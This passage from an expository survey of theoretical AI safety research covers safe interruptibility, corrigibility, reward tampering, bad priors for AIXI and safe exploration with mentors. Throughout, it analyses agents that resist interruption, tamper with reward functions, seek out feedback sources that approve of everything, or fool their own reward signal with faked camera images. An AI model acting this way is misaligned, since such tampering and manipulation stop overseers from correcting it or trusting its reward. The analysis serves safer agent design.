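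$$\text{Q-learning: } r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')\qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r_t+\gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}).$$

Q-learning updates its estimates using the best next action, even if an interruption prevents the agent from taking it. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, including any forced one, so interruptions lower its estimates.

Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample for Sarsa has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to the second, where it can earn 1 again. An operator interrupts the agent in the second state at least half the time, forcing an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying 1.8. Interruptions reduce the value of moving to less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning still learns that moving is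 better. A small change to Sarsa fixes this. After an interruption, its update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

Like Q-learning, a TI-ignoring agent evaluates the present as if all its later actions would follow its own best plan. MIRI's *New paper: "Safely interruptible agents"* (2016) called the result a new approach to corrigibility.

The proofs for Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa require a finite world in which the agent can reach any state from any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version for an ideal agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. This agent acts on the first hypothesis in its list that is consistent with its history, and occasionally explores at random. AIXI was not a good candidate because, without extra exploration, it may never learn to act optimally.

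Under safe interruptibility, the button can't work every time, because an agent that never gets to finish what it was doing in some situation can't learn what would have happened there. The definition therefore lets some presses fail, as long as the probability that a press works approaches 1. For the ideal agent, this probability at step $t$ is $1-1/\log(t+1)$. With natural logarithms, about 7% of presses would still have no effect after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the probability could rise faster.

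They were also unsure whether every learning algorithm can easily be fixed. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classifies policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, as not safely interruptible, although a simple modification sometimes helps. This limits where the result applies, because developers commonly use such methods to train language models by reinforcement learning.

### What indifference leaves out

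An agent that doesn't resist correction may still make correction impossible, so Everitt and Hutter distinguish three properties. Tolerance means the agent has no incentive to stop the user from updating its objective. Maintenance means it has an incentive to keep the means of correction working, for instance by repairing a broken communication channel. Temperance means it avoids changes that would be hard to reverse if the user later objected. An agent is weakly corrigible if it has only tolerance and strongly corrigible if it has all three.

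The TI-ignoring agent does no more than tolerate changes to its reward function. Suppose it can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. Even if it knows that the user wants at most a million diamonds and will then change the reward function, it starts the process, because its current reward function values every diamond. When the user makes the change, the agent accepts it, but neither of them can stop the process.

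Designers can try to make the TI-ignoring agent cautious through its reward function. For example, if the function penalized stepping on the parameter tiles, the agent would walk around them. Everitt and Hutter consider it an open question whether anyone could write such penalties reliably for a complex world.

Outside the Canberra group, Holtman (2020) developed a related design in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*. The design adds a safety layer with a dedicated input terminal that lets people close loopholes in the agent's utility function, give the agent new goals, or force it to switch itself off.

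### Three assumptions behind the TI-ignoring agent

A TI-ignoring agent provably has no incentive to tamper with its reward function if the function is private, uninformative and state-based. Each condition rules out an arrow, or a use of an arrow, that would reconnect the function to the agent's reward.

A reward function is private if it doesn't affect the rest of the world. It stops being private if others can read it and respond to it. Suppose a supplier brings extra diamonds only to robots whose rock parameter is 1. The agent would then have a reason to visit the rock tile, even though it still scores its plans with the original function. Everitt and Hutter mention open-source game theory, in which programs can read each other's code and an agent may need to change its reward function to make a good contract.

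If the reward function is uninformative, learning its future setting won't help the agent choose better actions. But a real update can easily be informative. If a user lowers the reward for rocks after discovering that they block the only exit, the agent can learn something about the exit from the update. The agent may then have a reason to influence when and how the user makes updates, though only to learn more from them.

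A state-based reward function scores the rocks, the diamonds and the agent's position, but not its own parameters. It can still penalise the agent for stepping on the tiles, because that penalty is based on the agent's position. If the designers instead penalised any change in the parameters, the agent would lose reward whenever the user corrected them, and it would have a reason to resist.

The agent also has to keep planning on the false belief that its goal won't change. A learning system that becomes good at predicting its own behaviour might correct that belief. Everitt and Hutter warn that designers may need to take care that an agent doesn't accidentally learn the more accurate, TI-considering view.

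### When the agent learns what people want

Designers can rarely write down the right reward function in advance, so they may have the agent learn it from feedback while it acts. In another version of the grid, the user's two parameters are each 1 or −1 at random, and the agent doesn't know which. An expert on the near side of the grid tells the agent the correct values. A fool on the far side approves of everything, so he always answers 1 for both. A naive learner treats all feedback as correct.

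In the earlier example with one diamond and three rocks, an agent that asks the expert delivers only what the user wants, which is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2 on average. If it asks the fool, it delivers everything and credits itself with 4, but the user's average utility is 0.

| Source of feedback | Value to a naive learner | Value to a direct learner | User's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2 | 2 | 2 |
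| Fool | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The naive learner goes to the fool. An agent that optimises its current reward function doesn't seek out the fool, but the two ways of treating time inconsistency (TI) no longer work equally well. A TI-considering agent tries to keep whatever function it has. If the expert and the fool both chase it around the grid, it runs from both, and once one catches it, it runs only from the other. A TI-ignoring agent wanders until it meets one of them and believes what it is told. It usually ends up with the right goal, but only because the designers placed the expert closer, which makes it more likely to meet the expert first.

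Direct learning makes the agent's reward depend on the user's true parameters, which the agent never observes. The agent treats feedback purely as evidence about them. In the 2019 version of the paper, this design appears as uninfluenceable reward modelling. The direct learner knows that the fool approves of everything, so the fool's answer doesn't change its beliefs and it goes to the expert. As with value reinforcement learning, the agent can't expect on average to push its beliefs in a convenient direction. It also has a reason to keep the user able to give feedback, and to avoid drastic steps while it is unsure of the goal. Direct learning can therefore provide all three corrigibility properties.

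All of this depends on the agent knowing how likely each answer is, given the user's true preferences and the situation in which the agent hears it. The agent can't learn this from its data, because it never sees the true preferences, so the designers have to supply it. If they tell the agent that the fool is as reliable as the expert, it may ask both and average their answers. It then becomes confident in a wrong goal, and may no longer have any reason to preserve the user's ability to correct it.

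Everitt argues in the thesis that learning human preferences by observation does not prevent reward corruption. This includes cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where faulty sensors can cause an agent to misread a person's actions. Uncertainty about human preferences removes the incentive to tamper if the agent understands its evidence, but otherwise much of the original problem returns.

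Everitt and Hutter suggest a partial safeguard in which the agent ignores future changes to its account of feedback, just as a TI-ignoring agent ignores changes to its reward function. It would then have no reason to stop the designers from fixing the account. Without this safeguard, a direct learner with a mistaken account may not even tolerate correction.

Counterfactual reward needs less from the designers in one respect. They choose a safe policy, for example one that an agent learned in a closed simulation up to a modest level of competence. The real agent then works in four steps:

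1. It predicts the states and feedback that a plan would lead to.
2. It uses everything it would know by then to infer what feedback the user would have given if the safe policy had been in control from the start.
3. It feeds this hypothetical feedback to a simple reward learner, which can take it at face value.
4. It scores the actual states of the plan with the resulting reward function.

In the grid, the safe policy stays on the near side, where it can reach only the expert. The agent therefore judges its plans by the expert's answer, even if it has talked to the fool. It can't change the feedback the safe policy would have received, so its only reason to influence its own feedback is to learn more. Stuart Armstrong has proposed a practical version for question-answering systems, in which chance determines whether the user reads the answer. If training counts only the unread answers, the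 system can't improve its score by influencing the reader.

The agent still has to infer the hypothetical feedback from what it has seen, which may take as much computation as direct learning. The designers also have to know that the safe policy really is safe. In return, the reward learner never has to interpret feedback that the agent has manipulated.

### Tampering with the input

None of these designs would stop an agent from deceiving a good reward function. In another version of the grid, the reward function receives only the agent's own camera image, which shows the agent's tile and the eight around it. Certain tiles add a fake diamond or a fake rock to the image. The fakes move with the agent and hide what is behind them, as if the agent had taped a photograph to the lens.

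The best plan for a standard agent is to memorise the way to the goal area, cover all nine tiles with fake diamonds and walk there blind. The agent's need to see provides some protection, because the fakes make the camera less useful for other tasks. That protection would disappear if the reward function had its own camera.

The remedy is Hibbard's idea of scoring states of the world as the agent's own model represents them. The agent knows that the diamonds in the picture are fake, so adding them earns no reward. In the diagram, the only chains from the camera to the reward now pass through the agent's decisions, so the agent benefits only from a clearer picture. The reward must depend on what the agent now believes about future states, because an agent that scored plans by what it would believe later could increase its reward by deceiving itself.

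The reward function also has to use the right part of the agent's beliefs. A neural network may not represent "diamond" and "picture of a diamond" in separate places, and its representation can change as it learns. Everitt and Hutter suggest training the reward function on the agent's internal state and updating it as that state changes. The updates would come from human feedback, so the design would also have to keep the agent from manipulating that feedback. An agent deployed in the real world would need both a remedy for tampering with its inputs and one of the designs that address tampering with its reward function.

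### Later work on incentives

Everitt has continued to work on agents' incentives at DeepMind. His publications include "Incentives for responsiveness, instrumental control and impact", a 2025 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. The distinction between control and impact matters for the designs above because an agent whose diagram shows no tampering incentive may still change its reward function. The TI-ignoring agent, for example, has no incentive to control the rock parameter, but it still affects the parameter when its shortest route crosses the tile.

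A broader objection applies to all incentive analysis, which predicts what an agent will do if it optimises its objective well. Critics who doubt that training produces reward-seeking agents would say that the trained system may not follow the objective in the diagram. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that real behaviour also depends on the training algorithm, the data and the random seed. They argue that the method still indicates how agents will behave as they become more capable, which is useful before anyone knows how to build such agents.

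The designs also assume that developers can find the relevant parts of the agent. They need a model that predicts states and a separate reward function that scores them, but many successful agents learn only which actions tend to lead to high reward. Everitt, Jonathan Richens and David Abel titled their 2025 machine-learning conference paper "General agents need world models". If that claim holds for agents trained without an explicit model, they contain one somewhere, but developers would still have to locate it and connect it to a reward function they trust.

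## How a bad prior undoes AIXI's optimality

An agent with a sound goal and an accurate reward signal can still behave badly if its starting beliefs are bad. In his 2005 book, Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". Leike examined what that could mean in his thesis, which Hutter supervised. He concluded that AIXI either fails each standard of optimality or meets it for reasons that have little bearing on how well it acts.

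### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that every other policy is too, provided the class of environments contains all computable ones.

If a rival does better in some environment than an agent that never does anything, the rival must at some point act where the idle agent does not. Another environment reproduces the history up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does nothing at that step and 0 forever if it does anything else. A short program can produce this environment from the finite history and one action, so the environment belongs to the class. The idle agent does better there, so the rival is not at least as good everywhere.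 The same argument shows that no policy is at least as good as another in every environment and better in some.

### Intelligence as a weighted average

Balanced Pareto optimality lets a policy lose in some environments if it gains more in others, with each environment counted according to its prior weight. Leike showed that a policy has this property exactly when it gets the highest score on a measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007:

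$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w_\nu V^\pi_\nu=V^\pi_\xi .$$

Here $V^\pi_\nu$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ from the first time step. The sum equals the policy's value in the mixture $\xi$, which AIXI maximises by definition. AIXI therefore gets the top score whenever the measure uses AIXI's own prior.

But there are many universal priors, because the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$ depends on which general-purpose computer (universal Turing machine) runs the programs. For pure prediction, this choice hardly matters. If a second machine can run the first one's programs after a four-bit prefix, no description grows by more than four bits, and the limit on the number of wrong predictions rises only slightly. A predictor also sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so it discovers its mistakes, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and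 Hutter proved that AIXI has no comparable protection against a bad choice of machine.

### The dogmatic prior

Their main example, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow almost any policy. The construction in Leike's thesis has three steps:

1. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, however poor, and a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. Give each environment a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows $\pi$. Once the agent does anything else, the twin pays 0 forever.
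3. Move a share $1-\varepsilon$ of every environment's weight to its twin.

Every computable environment still has some weight, so the result is a legitimate universal prior.

Suppose an agent has two buttons. In the real world, the left button always gives a reward of 0.2 and the right button always gives 1. In the twin, the left button also gives 0.2, but the first press of the right button ends all reward. Let $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ignore all other environments. The table gives average rewards per step.

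| | Real world | Twin | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's belief | 0.1 | 0.9 | |
| Always press left | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Press right | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The agent presses left and receives 0.2. Both worlds predicted that reward with certainty, so its belief in the twin becomes

$$\frac{0.9\times1}{0.9\times1+0.1\times1}=0.9,$$

exactly what it was before. After a million presses it is still 0.9. The agent goes on earning 0.2 per step in a world that would pay 1, and nothing it sees ever contradicts its fear. In the earlier example with Dud, Jackpot and Trap, a longer life made the right button more attractive. It makes no difference here, because a longer life raises the value of both choices in the same proportion.

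The general proof uses the same comparison. Departing from $\pi$ yields no reward in the twins and at most 1 in the original environments, so its expected reward is at most $\varepsilon$. Following $\pi$ has the same expected reward as under the original prior, because each twin matches its original while the agent follows $\pi$. AIXI therefore follows $\pi$ for as long as it expects a reward of more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. If the left button gave a reward of only 0.05, the agent would press right because it would have little to lose.

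A dogmatic prior can thus bring AIXI's intelligence score, as measured by some other universal prior, arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score. Leike and Hutter titled this result "Some AIXIs are Stupid". AIXI can also score badly without any change to AIXI itself if the prior used to measure intelligence is chosen to penalize it. Suppose that prior gives 99% of the weight to a world in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

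A prior can also disable an agent without making it fear a trap. Leike and Hutter's indifference prior does this to agents that care about only a fixed number of steps. The machine that defines the prior scrambles the agent's actions with a random string before they reach the environment. All strings are equally likely, so the agent expects the same rewards whatever it does. Leike's Gödel prior disables AIXItl, the resource-limited version of AIXI, which runs a program only after proving that the program doesn't overstate its own value. The machine for this prior works normally unless a search for contradictions in arithmetic succeeds, in which case it outputs an impossible value. To approve any program, AIXItl would therefore have to prove that arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that this can't be proved within arithmetic, so AIXItl never approves a program.

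### Why AIXI stops exploring

A better prior would avoid these cases, but it would not make AIXI asymptotically optimal. This standard requires the agent's value to approach that of the best policy in every environment $\mu$ in the class:

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\to0 .$$

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets a weaker version, in which only the average of this gap over time has to go to zero. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture for every fixed prior.

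Leike's version of the proof uses a world in which one action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step and exploring leads through a long stretch of zeros, which is longer the later the agent starts. If the agent explored infinitely often, the true value of its policy at those moments would approach 0, and so would its own estimate, because AIXI's estimates of its own policy's value become accurate. But AIXI always gives the real world some weight $w$, and it could get 1/2 there by not exploring, so its estimate can never fall below $w/2$. This is a contradiction, so the agent must stop exploring at some step. Another computable world is identical up to that step, after which exploring leads to a reward of 1 forever. In that world, AIXI never finds this reward and keeps getting 1/2. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

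In 2011, Lattimore and Hutter, in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked whether any agent could do better. They called a policy strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap itself vanishes and weakly so if its average does. They considered all deterministic computable environments and obtained three negative results:

- No deterministic policy is strongly optimal if the discount function is computable. Such a policy would eventually have to give up long runs of an action that seems worthless, and in some world a long run of that action unlocks a much higher reward.
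- No computable policy is even weakly optimal, because a program can predict the policy's next action and pay 1 for anything else.
- Under some very far-sighted discount functions, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal. The agent's planning horizon grows in proportion to its age, so each adequate bout of exploration takes up a fixed share of its life.

With geometric discounting, they found a weakly optimal agent, though it is incomputable. It goes through a list of hypotheses and acts on the first one that fits everything it has seen. At step $k$ it also has a $1/k$ chance of starting a burst of random actions lasting about $\log k$ steps. In its first million steps, it would explore about 14 times, for around a hundred steps in total. The bursts become rarer, so the average reward lost to exploration shrinks, but they also become longer, so they can reveal rewards that take many steps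 to reach.

Lattimore's thesis extended weak optimality to environments that involve chance. His agent, BayesExp, normally follows AIXI, but when the information it could gain exceeds a slowly falling threshold, it explores for a whole planning horizon. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), by Peter Sunehag and Hutter, describes a different agent, which acts on the most favourable hypothesis that is still plausible. Their proofs cover finite and compact classes of environments, which are much smaller than AIXI's class.

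### Acting on one sampled world

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores without a separate rule for when to explore. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a version in which the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a period that covers nearly all of its discounted future reward, and then draws again.

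In the dogmatic example, each draw has a 10% chance of picking the real world. When that happens, the agent presses right and discovers a reward of 1. The chance that it is still pressing left falls to about 12% after 20 draws and about 0.5% after 50, so a dogmatic prior can only delay this agent.

Leike and colleagues proved that the agent's expected gap from the best policy goes to 0 in every environment in its class, as long as the prior gives each one positive weight. If the agent samples an environment that is too optimistic, it gets less reward than predicted and learns something from this. If it samples one that is too pessimistic, it may learn nothing, but it still has some chance of later sampling a more accurate environment, whose policy earns more than the pessimistic one predicted.

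An agent with this guarantee can collect less reward than one without it. Suppose there are 101 buttons. The first gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. With a moderate discount, a Bayesian agent that considers each of the other 100 buttons equally likely to be the best keeps pressing the first button and loses 0.01 per step. A Thompson agent tries about 50 of the others before it finds the best one. Over 100 steps, the Bayesian agent loses 1 unit of reward and the Thompson agent loses about 50.

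Thompson sampling also isn't strongly optimal. In one of the paper's examples, the agent keeps returning to a path that might have opened since its last visit, and each time it commits to a second bad step before turning back. The 2016 paper left open whether any policy that uses chance could be strongly optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) showed that one can be, for agents with a bounded planning horizon. The agent in that proof makes exploratory expeditions less and less often as they become less informative.

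### When mistakes can be undone

Asymptotic optimality doesn't depend on what happens in any finite period, so an agent could act badly for its first million years and still be asymptotically optimal. A trapped agent also counts as optimal, because once every action gives a reward of 0, no policy can do better. If the twin in the dogmatic example were the real world, the Thompson agent would press right just as readily and get no reward from then on.

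Regret, the shortfall from the best policy's total reward, does include such losses. A problem is learnable in this sense if regret is sublinear, so that regret per step goes to 0. General reinforcement learning is not learnable in this sense. Suppose one action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Whichever it chooses, it loses 1 per step forever in one of the two possible worlds.

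Leike and colleagues therefore add an assumption that they call recoverability:

$$\sup_\pi\Big|\mathbb E^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big]-\mathbb E^{\pi}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big]\Big|\to0 .$$

The first term is the value available at step $t$ to an agent that has acted optimally from the start. The second is the value for an agent that has followed some other policy $\pi$ until then and now switches to the optimal one. The difference must go to 0 even for the worst $\pi$. In such an environment, any policy whose expected gap goes to 0 has sublinear regret if the discount weights are positive and decreasing and the planning horizon grows more slowly than time.

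Geometric discounting satisfies the conditions on the weights but makes recoverability hard to achieve. Suppose an agent needs five steps without reward to recover from a mistake. With $\gamma=0.9$, it loses 41% of the available value, no matter how old it is. With $\gamma_t=e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, whose horizon lengthens over time, it loses only about 2.5% at step 10,000, and less after that.

The theorem is therefore most useful where the safety risks are smallest. A household robot can recover from putting a cup on the wrong shelf, but it may not be able to recover from starting a fire.

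### The search for a neutral prior

The dogmatic agent updates its beliefs correctly and plans perfectly, so more computing power would not change its behaviour. More experience would not help either, because the agent avoids the one experience that could correct it. For safety, this means designers can't rely on an agent's intelligence to correct a bad prior. They would have to choose the prior well, and nobody has found a neutral one.

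Leike and Hutter accept the objection that dogmatic priors rely on unnatural machines, and suggest using these machines as test cases in the search for a natural universal machine. But it is hard to define "natural" in a way that excludes them. Markus Müller tried in 2010 by letting machines simulate one another at random, with shorter translation programs more likely, and looking for a stable distribution over machines, but he found that none exists.

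Another idea is to require short translation programs between the chosen machine and some reference machine. The dogmatic machine in the two-button example needs at most four extra bits to run the reference machine's programs. For the reference machine to run the dogmatic machine's programs, the translation program needs a fixed overhead plus a description of $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, and "always press left" is a short description. The requirement would therefore exclude dogmas about complicated policies more readily than dogmas about simple ones, and someone would still have to choose the reference machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial answer. If some class of machines is well suited to learning, that class can't allow arbitrary weights on universal machines or mixtures, since this freedom makes the bad priors possible.

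Restricting the environments can help too. Hutter's older theorem shows that the Bayesian agent is strongly optimal if it considers only finite worlds where it can always get from any state to any other, and its planning horizon keeps growing. An agent that cares only about its next reward also predicts sequences well under any universal prior, because the threat of later punishment can't influence it. Both remedies give up much of the generality that made AIXI interesting.

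AIXI is still optimal in an exact sense. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, although others may do better in particular environments. This is balanced Pareto optimality again, and Leike's results are compatible with it. The paper also describes the prior as mathematically motivated from first principles and "not an arbitrary choice". First principles may favour short descriptions, but they don't determine which machine to use to measure description length.

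Hutter, Quarel and Catt updated the theory in a 500-page textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The abstract on Google DeepMind's page for the book still calls AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". This partly agrees with Leike and Hutter, who allowed in 2015 that AIXI might remain a gold standard but called it a relative theory that depends on the choice of machine. In *new intro textbook on aixi*, a LessWrong discussion, a co-author of Hutter's writes that the book draws on Leike's work in many places and is less optimistic about convergence guarantees than its 2005 predecessor. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) again cites the dogmatic prior as a reason why AIXI may never learn to act optimally.

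A forum discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* considers keeping a Bayesian agent, which might seem safer than building one that explores every trap. One participant replies that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior, so calling an agent Bayes-optimal doesn't indicate how much risk it will take. Depending on its prior, the agent might avoid a trap or go straight into it.

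## Exploring safely when mistakes can be fatal

An agent that tries everything may fall into a trap, but if it avoids everything unfamiliar, it may miss far better options for the rest of its life. Greater intelligence doesn't remove this dilemma, because an agent that can't tell a trap from the way to endless reward can only guess. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell problem" and sorts approaches to safe exploration by the extra assumption each makes to get around it. Most of the Canberra group's designs assume that the agent can ask a trusted mentor for help.

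### Death as missing probability

Some of the programs among AIXI's hypotheses produce percepts for a while and then stop. No general method can weed them out, because that would require solving the halting problem. The probabilities that such a hypothesis assigns to the next percept can therefore add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies:

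$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t)=1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

If an environment gives one percept a probability of 0.6 and the only other percept 0.3, the agent has a 10% chance of dying at that step. A dead agent can't act again, because its policy chooses an action only after a percept arrives.

Martin and colleagues proved that a reward maximiser treats death exactly like a permanent state with a reward of 0. The 0 arises automatically, because a future without percepts adds nothing to the expected total reward. Adding the same constant to every reward normally leaves an agent's preferences unchanged, but here it can reverse them because the constant isn't added in futures where the agent is dead.

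Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 has three options. A safe job gives a reward of 0.5 per step. A dangerous job gives 0.8, but at every step the agent has a 10% chance of dying before it receives that step's reward. The agent can also jump off a cliff. The table gives the expected discounted totals.

| Option | Rewards between 0 and 1 | Every reward lowered by 1 | Every reward lowered by 1, and death set to −1 per step |
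|---|---|---|---|
| Safe job | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Dangerous job | 3.8 | −0.9 | −6.2 |
| Jump | 0 | 0 | −10 |

With the original rewards, the agent takes the safe job. With the lowered rewards, it jumps off the cliff, and if there were no cliff it would take the dangerous job, where its losses are likely to end sooner. The original order returns in the last column, so designers can avoid the reversal by modelling death explicitly and shifting its reward along with the others. Martin and colleagues proved that if rewards can't be negative, an agent that knows its environment never chooses certain death while a better option exists, and that if all rewards are negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can.

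An agent that has to learn about its environment can also come to underestimate its own risk of dying. Suppose it works at the dangerous job, where it has a 10% chance of dying at each step, and starts out giving equal weight to this world and to a safe one that is otherwise identical. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous world by 0.9. After 50 steps, it gives that world a probability of about 0.5% and puts its chance of dying at the next step at 0.05%, when the real chance is still 10%. Only its death could count as evidence for the dangerous world, so everything it observes while alive suggests that it is safe. Someone who watched a thousand such agents wouldn't make this mistake, because they would see about a hundred die at the first step.

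Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of the chance of death goes to zero along the path it actually takes, even if the true chance doesn't. Its estimate for other paths can stay high. An agent that never jumps off a cliff gets no evidence about jumping, so it may go on believing that the fall would kill it, even as it becomes sure that it will live forever. An exploring agent therefore becomes less careful about the risks it has been lucky enough to survive.

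Martin and colleagues also saw a possible use for negative rewards. An agent made suicidal by them would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself until it became dangerous. Designers wouldn't have to specify a forbidden condition that a clever agent might get around. But a suicidal agent is also dangerous, and its designers would need to give it a relatively safe way to die, which Martin and colleagues call a significant design challenge.

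### Why asymptotically optimal agents come to grief

AIXI can go on believing that a cliff is dangerous because it can stay away from it. An asymptotically optimal agent is not free to stay away, because its value must approach the best available in every computable environment. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that in a dangerous world such an agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself.

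The theorem covers any event, including the agent's destruction. An event stays accessible if some situation that a program can recognise keeps recurring, and each time it does, the agent could follow a certain computable policy for a fixed number of steps and have at least a fixed chance $\varepsilon$ of causing the event. If the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that the gap between its value and the best value shrinks to zero, then with probability 1 every event either happens or stops being accessible.

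The main assumption, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven", is that the agent's value in the real environment doesn't approach the maximum of 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't receive it nearly all the time. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only a limited number of times, although the opportunity keeps recurring.
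2. Another computable world is identical to the real one until the agent tries it once more, after which every reward is 1 forever.
3. The agent never makes that extra attempt, so it behaves the same way in both worlds, and its value stays below 1 by some margin.
4. In the second world it therefore passes up a value of 1 again and again, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. The agent must try every computable course of action without limit.
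5. If each attempt at a destructive course has a 1% chance of succeeding, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. Over unlimited attempts, the chance is zero.

The agent will come to harm unless it runs out of opportunities to do so. Cohen and colleagues describe an advanced agent without such opportunities as incapacitated, like a hospital patient who isn't allowed even a pen in case they hurt themselves with it. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but an agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it could no longer come to harm.

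A weaker version of the theorem holds for agents whose gap vanishes only on average: either the event happens, or the share of the agent's life in which it could happen shrinks to zero. The same result holds for the known asymptotically optimal agents, including Thompson sampling, even without the No Heaven assumption, because of how they explore.

The theorem gives no time limit, so an agent might do useful work for a very long time before a disaster. It also doesn't apply to an agent that can rule out some computable worlds in advance. But it undermines asymptotic optimality as a goal for designers. The result is more worrying than the familiar fact that agents designed for recoverable worlds fall into traps, because asymptotic optimality doesn't penalise an agent for traps it has already fallen into, yet pursuing it still dooms the agent. Since the theorem covers every event, the agent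 would also eventually cause any accident to bystanders that remained accessible.

One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he might have been missing out on flight all his life. AIXI makes the same choice when it stops exploring. In one example from the paper, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can always get a reward of 1/2 per step, and a second action might start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time. At the beginning, trying the second action has a value of 0.59, so the agent tries it. If it tries again at step 100 and fails, another attempt is worth at most 0.46, and it gives up for good. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, but the dogmatic prior shows that a Bayesian agent may also give up on something harmless and valuable.

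### Learning from a mentor

Parents handle the dilemma by keeping a child's surroundings safe enough that a mistake may injure the child but not kill them. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, either a person or a policy that people already trust. Mentee keeps beliefs about both the world and the mentor's policy. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. The rest of the time, it maximises expected reward.

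In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so there is a limit to how much the mentor can teach it. The guarantee assumes that Mentee's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's true policy, and that Mentee's planning horizon stays bounded.

In a small simulated grid with traps, the agent Mentee had a mentor that knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked its mentor for help on about 7% of steps.

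However, Mentee is safe only when it explores. When it acts for itself, it follows its best guess about the world, and a wrong guess about an unfamiliar situation can still be fatal. A mentor watching it act wouldn't necessarily prevent this. People avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because they never think of them, and they might not recognise the danger in time if an agent began one.

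Stronger guarantees are possible in simpler worlds. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that an agent with a mentor can bring its regret per step down to zero even when some mistakes are permanent. The agent needs a measure of how similar two states are, and the regret bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the state. *Learning When Not to Learn* considers an agent that has no mentor but can fall back on a safe action.

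### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, made the agent cautious when it acts for itself as well. The agent ranks its hypotheses by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they account for more than a share $\beta$ of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them:

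$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta_t}V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}).$$

In the earlier example with Dud, Jackpot and Trap, the agent risked ruin for a higher average reward. With $\beta=0.9$, a pessimistic agent keeps all three hypotheses, since Dud and Jackpot together cover only 86% of its belief. Pressing right is worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent presses left.

On its own, this agent would never find out about a jackpot, so it asks a mentor for help when the mentor might do much better. At each step it draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get if both were true. If this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over whenever the agent's best worst-case value is 0. As with Mentee, the agent eventually matches its mentor,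 and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero.

The agent also has a safety guarantee that Mentee lacks. Take any event $E$ that has never happened and that a program could detect within certain limits on time and memory. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the one to cause $E$ for the first time. The chance that it ever does is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

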